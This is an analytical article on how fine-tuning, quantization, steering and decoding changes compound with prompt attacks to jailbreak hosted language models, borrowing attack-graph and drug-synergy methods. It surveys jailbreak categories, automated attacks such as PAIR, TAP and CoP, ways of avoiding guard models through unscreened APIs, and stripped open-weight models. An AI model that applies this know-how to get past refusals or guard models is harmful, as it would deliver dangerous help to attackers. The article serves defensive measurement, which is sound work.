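# How small changes to a language model combine with prompt attacks to produce serious jailbreaks

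## Safety training, prompt attacks and changes made after testing

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies that offer such models as assistants train them to refuse requests for seriously harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon, and test those refusals before release. A jailbreak occurs when a safety-trained model gives the harmful help anyway. Jailbreaks usually start with a prompt written to get around the refusals. But somebody has often changed the model since its developer tested it, by training it further, compressing it to save memory, or changing how it runs. Each change may weaken refusals only slightly, and it is not obvious in advance whether its effect and that of a hostile prompt will compound, simply add up, or cancel out.

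### How a model generates text and learns to refuse

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt *x*, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply *y* is therefore a product with one factor per token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

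Since each token depends on all the earlier ones, a reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, and one that opens with agreement tends to continue as an answer. The rule for picking tokens is separate from the model. The software can always take the most likely token, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how often it picks an unlikely one.

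After its initial training on an enormous body of text, a language model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add one in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests with suitable replies, including harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make those replies more likely. In preference optimization, they use pairs of replies to the same request, with the better one marked, and shift probability toward that reply. Neither method reliably deletes what the model learned earlier, so harmful replies become much less likely but remain possible. The refusal also depends heavily on the first few tokens of the reply, which is part of the reason small changes can disrupt it.

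### Prompt attacks

A direct request is a harmful request sent unaltered. A prompt attack is input written to make the model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers often use "jailbreak" for both the prompt and the result, but distinguishing them is useful because many prompt attacks fail.

The simplest kind of prompt attack is a fixed template, a piece of text into which the attacker can insert any request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, sorts single-message attacks into eight categories by how they work and reports results for eleven attacks on eight open models. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding the request, ordering the model to drop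 its rules, and altering the wording were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. Putting the request in a context where it looks legitimate seems to work better than disguising its text. However, the low rate for encoding could mean either that the models refused the requests or that they could not decode them.

Automated attacks search for a prompt that works instead of using a fixed text. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes methods in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply, and revises the prompt after each refusal. PAIR, one of the best known, often needs fewer than twenty queries. TAP extends PAIR by exploring a branching tree of candidate prompts and discarding the weak ones, and CoP combines several principles of persuasion. All three need only the target's replies, so they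 can be used by a black-box attacker, who can send prompts and read replies but cannot see or change the model. White-box attacks use the model's internals, for instance to compute which characters to append to a request. Prompts computed on one open model sometimes work on other models, but Maple and colleagues caution that such transfer is unreliable.

### Changes made after safety training

A model perturbation is any change to a model, or to how it is run, after its safety training. Four kinds matter most, and people make all of them for ordinary reasons.

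Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and developers use it to make a general model good at a particular job, such as writing code or answering a company's customers. Quantization stores the model's numerical weights at lower precision. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of sixteen values and takes up about a quarter of the original's space, so it fits on a phone, a laptop or a cheaper server. Kaya (2026) observes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that a third party often makes such a copy with a single command.

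Steering changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. While the model runs, the developer adds a fixed vector to its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. Developers do this to make replies more helpful or keep them in a required format without paying for retraining. Decoding settings control how the software picks tokens, and developers and hosts adjust them to get more varied or more consistent text.

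These changes are made for other purposes, but they may also alter refusals, which depend on the same weights, activations and token probabilities as everything else the model does. The effect has to be measured for each kind of change, and its size varies a good deal.

### Who changes the model and who attacks it

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. In the one relevant here, a developer or host changes a model for ordinary reasons, and a black-box attacker who never cooperates with them then encounters the changed model. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) use this threat model for their experiments in *Steering Externalities*. They treat the original weights and a fixed steering vector as one target. The attacker cannot see or alter the vector and need not know that it exists. The researchers test the target first with direct requests, then with automated attacks that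 adapt to its replies.

In much of the earlier work on these techniques, by contrast, the attacker does the steering or fine-tuning, which requires far more access. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of models that companies offer as online services, distinguishes users who can only query the model from customers who can upload training data and suppliers who can tamper with the model before it reaches the host. The threat model above includes only query-only users, and anyone with an account can be one.

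A black-box attacker may know more than the term suggests. If a hosted service runs a modified version of a public model, the attacker can't see the modification but can download the original and practice on it in private, with full access.

The threat model matters most for hosted models because, as Kaya points out, anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safety training directly. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this takes a few hundred training examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Many people can skip this work because others have already released stripped models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which surveys repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, traces about 1,800 repackaged copies to one producer's 192 stripped models. Whether quantization and a clever prompt compound hardly matters to someone who already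 has one of these models.

Attackers have only prompts to work with when the weights are secret, when the model is too large for their hardware, or when they want something that only the hosted product has, such as its connection to other tools. Every weakness the host has accidentally introduced then matters. However, the provider of a hosted model can monitor requests and close accounts, which is impossible once the weights are on someone else's machine. Small local models are still useful as evidence because researchers can change one thing at a time in them, and much of what is known about quantization and refusals comes from them.

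### Measuring attack success

Researchers measure a model's resistance by sending it a standard list of harmful requests and counting failures. Xiong and colleagues use a 400-request version of HarmBench, a widely used list. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that the model complied with, according to a judge. The judge is usually another language model, because a single experiment can produce many thousands of replies.

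An ASR should be compared with the rate of unsafe replies to direct requests, since some models comply with those too. Across the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for direct requests to 18.65% under attack. For violent crimes they rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so a very low rate on direct requests did not indicate resistance to prompt attacks. However, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. These models may have detected the attacks, failed to interpret them, or given replies that the judge failed to interpret. The data are not enough to tell which.

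The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. Published figures do not all count attempts in the same way. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three measures that can give quite different numbers for the same experiment: an average over attempts, the number of requests for which any attempt succeeded, and the number for which any of several versions of the attack succeeded.

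The judges that score attacks also make errors. Some early methods only searched the reply for phrases of refusal. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates the request into a language with little training data. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. They read 50 final replies from one of the target models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so those replies contained neither a refusal nor any help.

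Better judges still make mistakes in both directions. On a set of replies with human labels, the judge in the MLCommons benchmark missed 16.4% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe replies would report an ASR of at least 37.9%, and the overall ASR under attack was 18.65%. The labeled replies must have been harder to judge than average, so the error can't simply be subtracted. Kaya found a judge that was too lenient. It marked 21.1% of one small model's replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% according to human labels. Kaya had supplied the opening words of those replies, and many broke off at a length limit just as they began to comply. The judge tended to mark a reply as harmful only if the harmful content actually appeared in it.

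A judge whose accuracy shifts along with the model is the worst case for comparing an original model with a changed one, and there is some evidence that this happens. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that a first judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with that judge on only 1,437 of them. On a balanced selection from this set, four other judges did little better than guessing. For replies to unmodified harmful requests, the accuracy of one of these four ranged from 45% on one model to 58% on another. These figures are not error rates for all replies, because people labeled only the replies that the first judge had flagged. Still, a perturbation that changes a model's style, such as making it answer in a data format, could change the ASR even if the replies were no more or less harmful, so an experiment that checks a sample of replies from both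 versions by hand deserves more trust.

### From developer to user

A model can pass through many hands before it reaches a user. One example is Meta's Llama, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Meta trained its chat version of Llama to refuse harmful requests and tested it before release. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained Llama models further on examples of step-by-step reasoning. Red Hat (2025), a software company, then quantized DeepSeek's versions, including one with 70 billion parameters, and published them for use with a popular program for serving models. A host can make one of these versions available at a web address, and an app developer can use it to build a product for users.

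Meta's safety tests covered the model that Meta released, and nobody in this chain is obliged to repeat them. MAIAM describes this as a general problem, because a safety evaluation covers one specific artifact and no mechanism ensures that its derivatives are evaluated before people use them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) likewise notes that organizations may reuse other people's fine-tuned models without redoing the original safety work. People who compress models do test them, but mostly not for safety. Kaya remarks that capability is usually all that people check in a 4-bit copy. Consistent with this, Red Hat's model card for another of its quantized models, *Qwen3-30B-A3B-quantized.w4a16*, describes an evaluation on a leaderboard of general ability and on reasoning tasks.

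The fine-tuning step can be large. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training on a large body of code, followed by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on programming tasks. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into the original, and Cursor confirmed the connection after users spotted traces of it. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), that Cursor reaches Kimi K2.5 through a platform hosted by a third company, Fireworks AI.

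Hosts can also change a model without changing its name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists possible changes including quantization, fine-tuning, added safety layers, altered prompts and new decoding defaults. *DiFR* (2025) compared five public services for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with reference copies and found that three diverged more than the others from the full-precision version. This suggests that the three were configured differently, not necessarily that they ran a worse model. Zhou and colleagues report a larger check from mid-2024, in which 11 of 31 hosted Llama services differed from Meta's reference weights. A safety benchmark can also end up testing a modified version of a model. One of the eight models in the MLCommons study was an 8-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B because the host served that version.

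Documentation for open models often omits how their safety was tested. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. It found that 75.2% had a section on safety, but these sections often gave general warnings without saying how the model had been tested or what kind of attack made it fail. A company that keeps its weights private can test a model's safety after a customer fine-tunes it. OpenAI's fine-tuning service appears to do this, since *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) includes logs of a safety evaluation run on a customer's newly tuned model. With open weights, those who fine-tune, compress or host the model each have to decide to run such a test themselves.

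## What attack graphs and exploit chains say about combined weaknesses

Computer security has long had a similar problem. Scanning software can list the flaws on each machine in a network, but the list does not show what an intruder could do by combining them. Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* describes an intruder on the internet who wants full control of the Linux machine that runs a company's database. A firewall lets outsiders reach only the company's web server. The intruder takes over that server through a bug, then uses a misconfigured web proxy to find which programs on the Linux machine accept connections. One is a chat program with a flaw that gives the intruder an ordinary user's account. From that account, the intruder exploits a flaw in a utility for scheduling commands and gains full control of the machine.

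Some of these flaws look minor on their own. The proxy only reveals information, and the scheduling flaw is useless to anyone without an account on the machine. They are dangerous together because each step of the attack gives the attacker something the next step needs. Security researchers call such a sequence an exploit chain.

### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a simple notation for such combinations. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, and the branches are ways to reach it, which the analyst divides until each is a single action. At an OR node, any one branch is enough. For example, someone who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the door or learn the combination. An AND node requires all of its branches. To overhear the combination, a thief must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers.

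The analyst gives each action a value and works upward to the goal. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible if any of its branches is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of its branches are. If the values are costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

Comparing the costs of different attacks can show that a defense helps less than it seems to. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. Paying that person better might raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, but the thief would then switch to another method that costs $60,000. Similarly, Schneier argues that longer encryption keys hardly improve the security of PGP, an email encryption program, because recording what the victim types is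 already much easier than breaking the encryption.

The attacker's character and resources also matter. Schneier notes that bored graduate students are unlikely to try bribery or blackmail, so an analyst who is worried only about them can ignore those branches. Many variations on attack trees followed, and *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) puts the number of related methods at more than thirty.

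### From trees to graphs

Unlike an attack tree, which breaks down a goal, an attack graph tracks what the intruder has gained so far. Sheyner and colleagues showed how to generate attack graphs automatically in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). Each node in their graphs is a state of the whole network, including which services are running, which machines can connect to each other, and what the intruder controls. Each arrow is a single exploit that changes the state.

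An exploit has preconditions, which must hold before the intruder can use it, and postconditions, which hold afterward. For the scheduling flaw, the preconditions are an ordinary account on the machine and a vulnerable copy of the utility. The postcondition is full control of the machine. A complete attack is a path from the starting state to a state where the intruder has reached the goal.

To find these paths, the researchers used a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can ever break a stated rule. Their rule was that the intruder never gets full control of the database machine without setting off an alarm. An ordinary model checker stops after finding one violation. They modified theirs to return every violation, so the graph includes all attacks that their model of the network allows and leaves out states that can't lead to a successful attack. The method scales poorly.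 Analyzing a network with two target machines took about five seconds, but adding two more machines, four more exploits and a more flexible firewall raised the time to two hours. The checking took only five minutes of that, and most of the time went into building the graph.

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) stores separate facts, such as "this server has this flaw", and derives new facts from general rules instead of listing states of the whole network. One rule is that an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a remotely exploitable flaw, the program is running, and the attacker can connect to it. This is an AND step because all three conditions must hold. Rules that lead to the same conclusion form an OR because any one of them is enough. Another rule is that an attacker who controls one machine can connect to whatever that machine can reach, which lets the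 program find chains across a network.

MulVAL can analyze thousands of machines in seconds once it has the data. On a real network with hundreds of users, it found that software flaws allowed a violation of the access policy, and the administrators acted on the finding. Singhal and Ou (2011) explain in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* that this approach is much faster because the number of possible paths can grow exponentially with the size of a network, while the number of dependencies between pairs of facts grows only with the square of that size.

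Compact graphs of this kind usually assume monotonicity, which means that an attacker never has to give up one capability to gain another, so the program never needs to withdraw a fact it has derived. The assumption is reasonable for most network intrusions, but it causes problems when the target is a language model.

### Combining probabilities

The graphs described so far show what is possible but not how likely it is. In 2008, Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, added probabilities. They give each exploit *e* a score p(e), the chance that an attacker can and will carry it out if all its preconditions already hold. From these scores they calculate P(e), the chance that an attacker gets far enough to use the exploit and succeeds. If *e* has two preconditions, c₁ and c₂, both must hold:

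P(e) = P(c₁) × P(c₂) × p(e)

If either of two exploits, e₁ and e₂, can bring about a condition *c*, then:

P(c) = P(e₁) + P(e₂) − P(e₁) × P(e₂)

The subtraction avoids double-counting attackers who succeed both ways. In one of their examples, an attacker can get an account on a machine by one route with a 0.72 chance of success or by another with a 0.1 chance. The combined chance is 0.72 + 0.1 − 0.072 = 0.748. Both rules assume that the events are independent, and Wang and colleagues leave removing that assumption to future work.

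Singhal and Ou apply the same kind of calculation to a small company network. An intruder has a 0.2 chance of taking over the public web server. The database server has a flaw that is easier to exploit, with a 0.6 chance of success, but only the web server can connect to it. The chance that the intruder takes over the database server is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The chain is less likely to succeed than either exploit on its own, but the intruder could not take over the database server without both flaws.

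They then add office workstations, which can also connect to the database server and have a flaw in their web browser. The browser exploit works with probability 0.9 once a user opens a malicious page. There is a 0.8 chance that a user visits the intruder's own site. If the intruder has already taken over the company's web server, there is also a 0.5 chance that a user picks up the malicious page there, so this second route has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The rest follows from the two rules:

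1. The chance that a user opens a malicious page is 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.82.
2. The chance that the intruder takes over a workstation is 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.738.
3. The chance that the intruder controls the web server or a workstation is 0.2 + 0.738 − 0.148 = 0.790.
4. The chance that the intruder takes over the database server is 0.790 × 0.6 = 0.474.

The third line is slightly wrong because the two events are not independent. Taking over the web server also makes it easier to take over a workstation. Allowing for this gives a final answer of 0.466, and both figures round to the 0.47 that Singhal and Ou report. The workstations almost quadrupled the risk to the database by opening a second route to it. Singhal and Ou compare several fixes:

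| Fix | Chance that the intruder takes over the database server |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Patch the web server | 0.43 |
| Patch the workstations | 0.12 |
| Block workstations from connecting to the database | 0.12 |
| Patch the database server | 0 |

The order of the fixes is more credible than the exact numbers. For software flaws, Singhal and Ou converted ratings of high, medium and low difficulty into probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. An administrator would have to estimate the probabilities for users' behavior.

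### Cutting every path

A defender who can't fix everything needs to know which fixes would stop the intruder completely. A cut is a set of steps whose removal leaves no path to the goal, and it is minimal if restoring any one of those steps reopens a path. A graph can have several minimal cuts of different sizes. Sheyner and colleagues proved that finding the smallest is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large graph, but they also gave a fast way to find some minimal cut. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) gives an approximate method for choosing the smallest set of security measures, with a guaranteed limit on how far the result can be from the best answer.

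In an expanded version of the network with the chat program, Sheyner and Wing found a cut with only one step, the port scan through the misconfigured proxy. Fixing that misconfiguration, which looked like one of the least serious flaws, would block every attack in the graph. However, this result depends on a rule they wrote, which lets an intruder attack the chat program only after a scan has revealed it. An intruder who guessed that the program was there could skip the scan, and the cut would fail.

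Many defenses only work some of the time. The 2002 paper that Longstaff and Wing reprint gives each exploit an arbitrary chance of setting off an alarm and calculates that an intruder using the best strategy would succeed undetected with probability 0.2. Monitoring the connection between the two target machines reduces that probability to 0.025, while monitoring the database machine reduces it only to 0.16.

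The first of these results shows the same effect as Schneier's bribe. With the connection monitored, the intruder's original route would go undetected with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005. But the intruder can skip the first machine and attack the second from outside, which raises the probability to 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Someone who tested the new monitor only against the old route would overestimate its benefit by a factor of five.

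### Scoring a chain

Security teams commonly rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Wang and colleagues criticize CVSS for treating flaws one at a time. In Singhal and Ou's network, for instance, the database server's flaw scores 8.5, but it adds little risk when attackers can reach it only through a web server that is hard to break into.

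FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), from the nonprofit organization that owns CVSS, allows an analyst to score a chain by combining the easiest conditions for exploitation with the most serious impact. In its example, flaw A does severe damage but requires an account on the machine. Flaw B lets a remote attacker run code if a user cooperates, but does only limited damage. B provides the access that A requires, so a remote attacker who gets a user to cooperate can use the two together to do severe damage. The CVSS formulas give 7.8 for A, 6.3 for B and 8.8 for the chain.

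FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) treats chaining as guidance for analysts, not as a formal metric. It has no formula for combining the scores of two flaws. The analyst has to score the combination as if it were a single flaw, and list the separate flaws and their scores beside the result. The combined score can be higher than either separate score, even though the chain can't be more likely to succeed than its first step, because CVSS measures severity. The guide warns against using CVSS alone to assess risk.

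### A graph for a hosted model

The same elements can describe a language model that a company offers online. The attacker's goal is to obtain harmful output. The step is a prompt attack, and the barrier is a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or replies. A model perturbation is a precondition in a weaker sense than usual, as the dotted line indicates:

```
Attacker can send prompts     ─────┐
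Attacker has a prompt attack  ─────┼──>  Model complies with the request
Host runs a perturbed model   ·····┘                  │

v

Guard model misses it

│

v
                                     Harmful output reaches the attacker
```

A full graph would have a separate branch for each type of prompt attack and one for direct requests, all joined by an OR. It would have no branches that require access to the weights, which a black-box attacker lacks. If *q* is the chance that the model complies and *m* is the chance that the guard model then fails to flag the exchange, the attacker succeeds on a given attempt with probability *q* × *m*.

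Several lessons from network security apply here. Testing the model, the perturbation and the guard model separately does not show how safe the service is, just as listing a network's flaws does not show how safe the network is. An attacker will use whichever prompt attack works best, so training a model to resist one type may achieve little if another works nearly as well. It also helps to look for ways around a defence. If a host screens conversations in its own app but not requests sent through its API, an attacker can avoid the guard model by using the API.

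Attack probabilities are easier to estimate for language models than for computer networks. In network attack graphs, they are mostly expert guesses, such as converting a "high difficulty" rating into a probability of 0.2, because researchers can't repeat a break-in at the same company many times under controlled conditions. With a language model, researchers can send a thousand harmful requests with and without a perturbation and count the results. The judges that score the replies make mistakes, but these imperfect measurements are still better than expert guesses.

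### Weakened refusals and canceling effects

In a network, a missing precondition usually makes a step impossible. For example, an intruder without an account can't use the scheduling flaw. But prompt attacks sometimes work on the original model too, and a perturbation only changes how often they work. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time on the original model and 20% of the time on a fine-tuned version. Undoing the fine-tuning would halve the attacker's chance of success but not eliminate it, so the perturbation is not a cut.

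One way to represent this in a classical graph is to draw two routes to the harmful reply. The ordinary route has probability q₀ and is always available, and an additional route, with probability *x*, exists only if the host has changed the model. If the success rate on the changed model is q₁, the OR rule gives:

q₁ = q₀ + x − q₀ × x, and therefore x = (q₁ − q₀) / (1 − q₀)

With the numbers above, *x* is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. A true combination is also harder to recognize in a language model than in the two-step network. In the network, either flaw alone gave the intruder no chance of reaching the database, so any success showed that the flaws worked together. With a language model, the prompt attack and the perturbation may each cause some failures alone, so a high joint rate means little until it is compared with the rate expected from their separate effects.

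The formula fails when the perturbation makes the attack less successful, because *x* is a probability and would have to be negative. This violation of monotonicity is a realistic possibility. Heavy quantization might make a model worse at decoding disguised requests, which would weaken the attack as well as the refusals. Prompt attacks can also backfire without any perturbation, as they seem to have done on three of the larger models that Maple and colleagues tested.

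Networks are not perfectly monotonic either. In Sheyner and Wing's example, the exploit that takes over the web server also stops the web service, so an attacker who needed that service later would be worse off. Their graph can represent this because each node records the state of the whole network, whereas MulVAL's rules cannot withdraw a fact. For language models, the equivalent of Sheyner and Wing's more computationally demanding approach is to measure each combination directly instead of calculating its effect from its parts. The number of experiments grows quickly. Four perturbations that a host can either apply or leave out give sixteen versions of a model, and testing each against eight types of prompt attack takes 128 experiments, even with only one strength of each perturbation.

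### Repeated attempts and dependent steps

Wang and colleagues interpret their probabilities as the share of attackers who can and will carry out an exploit. They state that repeating an exploit makes no difference under this interpretation. The success of an attack on a language model depends more on chance, because the reply can differ each time, and another attempt takes very little effort.

If the guard model misses 10% of the harmful exchanges in the earlier example, the attacker succeeds on 1% of attempts against the original model and 2% against the fine-tuned one. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 39% against the original and 64% against the fine-tuned model. After 300 attempts, the chances are 95% and nearly 100%. A small perturbation can therefore matter much more to an attacker who makes a few dozen attempts than to one who makes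 hundreds. Schneier's costs are a useful alternative here, because the perturbation halves the average number of attempts per success, from 100 to 50, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make. An attacker can keep trying only while the host tolerates it. If the host closes an account after a few flagged prompts, the situation is more like the network example, in which a single alarm counts as failure.

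The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A model may refuse some requests almost every time and often comply with others. If a 10% average success rate comes from a 20% rate on half of the requests and zero on the rest, repeated attempts can succeed on at most half of the requests. The same problem arises when different prompt attacks are combined against one model. If two attacks each work on 30% of requests, the OR rule predicts that at least one will work on 51%. The true figure can range from 30%, if both work on the same requests, to 60%, if they never overlap.

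The error can be more dangerous for a barrier. Suppose 30% of a set of prompts would get the model to comply, and 10% would get past a guard model that screens them. Multiplying these rates gives a joint success rate of 3%, but if every prompt that gets past the guard model also gets the model to comply, the joint rate is 10%. This could easily happen with prompts that make a harmful request look legitimate, since both systems may make the same mistake. Unlike the shared web server in Singhal and Ou's network, this common cause does not appear in the diagram, and only a test of the model and its guard together would reveal it.

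## How to tell whether two weaknesses compound

To find out whether a model perturbation and a prompt attack compound, a researcher has to measure four attack success rates on the same list of harmful requests:

| | Direct requests | Prompt attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | *b* | *q* |
| Perturbed model | *p* | *j* |

The background rate, *b*, is how often the original model complies with direct requests. The rate is *p* with the perturbation alone, *q* with the prompt attack alone, and *j* with both. An experiment that attacks both versions of the model but sends no direct requests measures only *q* and *j*. If *j* is higher than *q*, the perturbation helps the attacker, but the extra failures might all be on requests that the perturbed model would answer without an attack.

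The four rates must also measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it makes no sense to compare the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds with the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This problem arises with automated attacks because they make many attempts, while researchers usually send a direct request once. The comparison still works if researchers treat the whole search as the attack and give it the same budget against both versions of the model.

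### Four yardsticks

The interaction is the difference between *j* and the rate expected from *b*, *p* and *q*. There are several reasonable ways to calculate that expected rate, and pharmacologists and epidemiologists, who ask the same question about pairs of drugs and pairs of health hazards, have argued about them for decades.

The least demanding yardstick is the stronger weakness alone. The combination passes if:

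j > max(p, q)

Foucquier and Guedj (2015) point out in *Analysis of drug combinations* that passing this test is only weak evidence of synergy. Two unrelated weaknesses will pass it if they break refusals on different requests.

Another yardstick is the sum of the gains, which adds the increase from each weakness to the background rate:

expected j = b + (p − b) + (q − b) = p + q − b

The independence baseline assumes that each weakness has its own separate chance of causing a failure, so the model refuses only if neither does:

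expected j = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

This counts the background twice, because *p* and *q* both include requests that the original model answers anyway. Treating the background as a separate route under the OR rule for attack graphs corrects the error:

expected j = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − b)

The last yardstick uses odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. If the perturbation multiplies the odds of compliance by one factor and the attack multiplies them by another, the two together should multiply them by both:

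expected odds(j) = odds(p) × odds(q) / odds(b)

Multiplying the rates themselves could give a result far above 100%, but odds always convert back to a possible probability.

For slight weaknesses, the three methods differ mainly in that multiplying the odds gives a much higher expected joint rate than the other two. Suppose a model complies with 1% of direct requests, a perturbation raises this to 3%, and an attack raises it to 10%. Adding the gains or assuming independence gives about 12% for the combination, while multiplying the odds gives 25%. A measured joint rate of 18% would be clearly higher than the first two estimates but clearly lower than the third.

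### A worked example

Xiong and colleagues measured all four rates for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The perturbation was a steering vector meant to make the model more compliant, and the prompt attack was the automated method CoP. The original model complied with 4% of direct requests. Steering alone gave 36%, the attack alone gave 73%, and the two together gave 93%.

| Yardstick | Calculation | Expected joint rate | Observed minus expected |
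|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger weakness alone | max(36, 73) | 73% | +20 points |
| Sum of the gains | 36 + 73 − 4 | 105% | −12 points |
| Independence baseline | 1 − 0.64 × 0.27 / 0.96 | 82% | +11 points |
| Multiplied odds | 0.5625 × 2.704 / 0.0417 = 36.5 to 1 | 97% | −4 points |

Without the correction for the background, the independence baseline is 83%. The combination is therefore synergistic by the independence baseline, but it is weaker than expected from either adding the gains, which gives an impossible 105%, or multiplying the odds.

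These results are consistent. Steering adds 32 harmful replies per hundred direct requests, but only 20 per hundred requests under attack. It removes a third of the original model's refusals of direct requests, and about three quarters of the refusals that remain under attack. Xiong and colleagues call steering a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks, which is a fair description of its effect on the remaining refusals but not on the number of harmful replies.

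The four rates come from an appendix. The main text gives slightly different figures for direct requests to this model, 2% without steering and 38.5% with it. With those figures and the same attack results, the sum of the gains is about 110%, the independence baseline is 83%, and multiplying the odds gives 99%, so the conclusions stay the same.

Chance is unlikely to explain the excess over the independence baseline. If each rate comes from 400 requests, a rough 95% interval is 90% to 95% for the joint rate and 78% to 85% for the baseline. The shortfall against multiplied odds is less certain because it depends heavily on the background rate, and 4% is only 16 of 400 requests. If the original model had complied with 10% of direct requests, multiplied odds would have given 93%, the observed rate, while the independence baseline would have moved by only one point.

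CoP also adapts to the model's replies, so it probably used different prompts against the steered model than against the original. The joint rate includes any benefit from that adaptation. This makes it the right measure of what an attacker could achieve, but it does not show how much more often the steered model would comply with the same prompts.

### Choosing a yardstick

Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, explain that effects interact when they fail to add up on a particular scale, and that changing the scale can often remove the interaction. In one of their examples, a study of lung cancer, smokers had 21.7 times the risk of people who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, people exposed to asbestos had 10.2 times the risk, and people with both exposures had 43.1 times. If the two increases in risk added, the combined figure would be 30.9, and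 if the risks multiplied, it would be 221.3. The observed figure is somewhat above the additive prediction, though not significantly, and far below the multiplicative one.

The purpose of that study was to find out whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. The additive scale was the useful one for this because it shows how many extra cases smoking causes in each group. A host deciding whether to steer a model similarly cares about the number of extra harmful replies, so the sum of the gains is a sensible yardstick, provided that the sum is below 100%.

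Some interactions exist on every scale. In another of Berrington de González and Cox's examples, a type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and a 33% lower risk in obese women. No change of scale can turn an increase into a decrease. The equivalent for a language model would be a perturbation that makes it comply more often with direct requests but less often under attack, so that the two weaknesses cancel out whichever scale is used.

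Two weaknesses can exceed the independence baseline together even if they have the same cause. Foucquier and Guedj describe a drug with a steep response curve, for which 4 units have an effect of 25% and 8 units have an effect of 91%. If a researcher treats the 8 units as 4 units each of two different drugs, the independence baseline is only 44%, so the drug appears to be synergistic with itself. Two half-strength copies of a single steering vector might seem to compound in the same way. In the Llama 3 result, the combination caused more failures than the independence baseline, but steering and the attack may both be weakening the same part of the model's refusal mechanism.

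Pharmacologists tried to resolve this ambiguity at a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, where they agreed that anyone who claims synergy should name the model of non-interaction behind the claim (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, *What is synergy?*, 2015). "Bliss synergy", for example, means an excess over the independence baseline. Jailbreak researchers would benefit from doing the same, since "amplifies" and "compounds" could refer to any of the four yardsticks.

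### When combining attacks does not help

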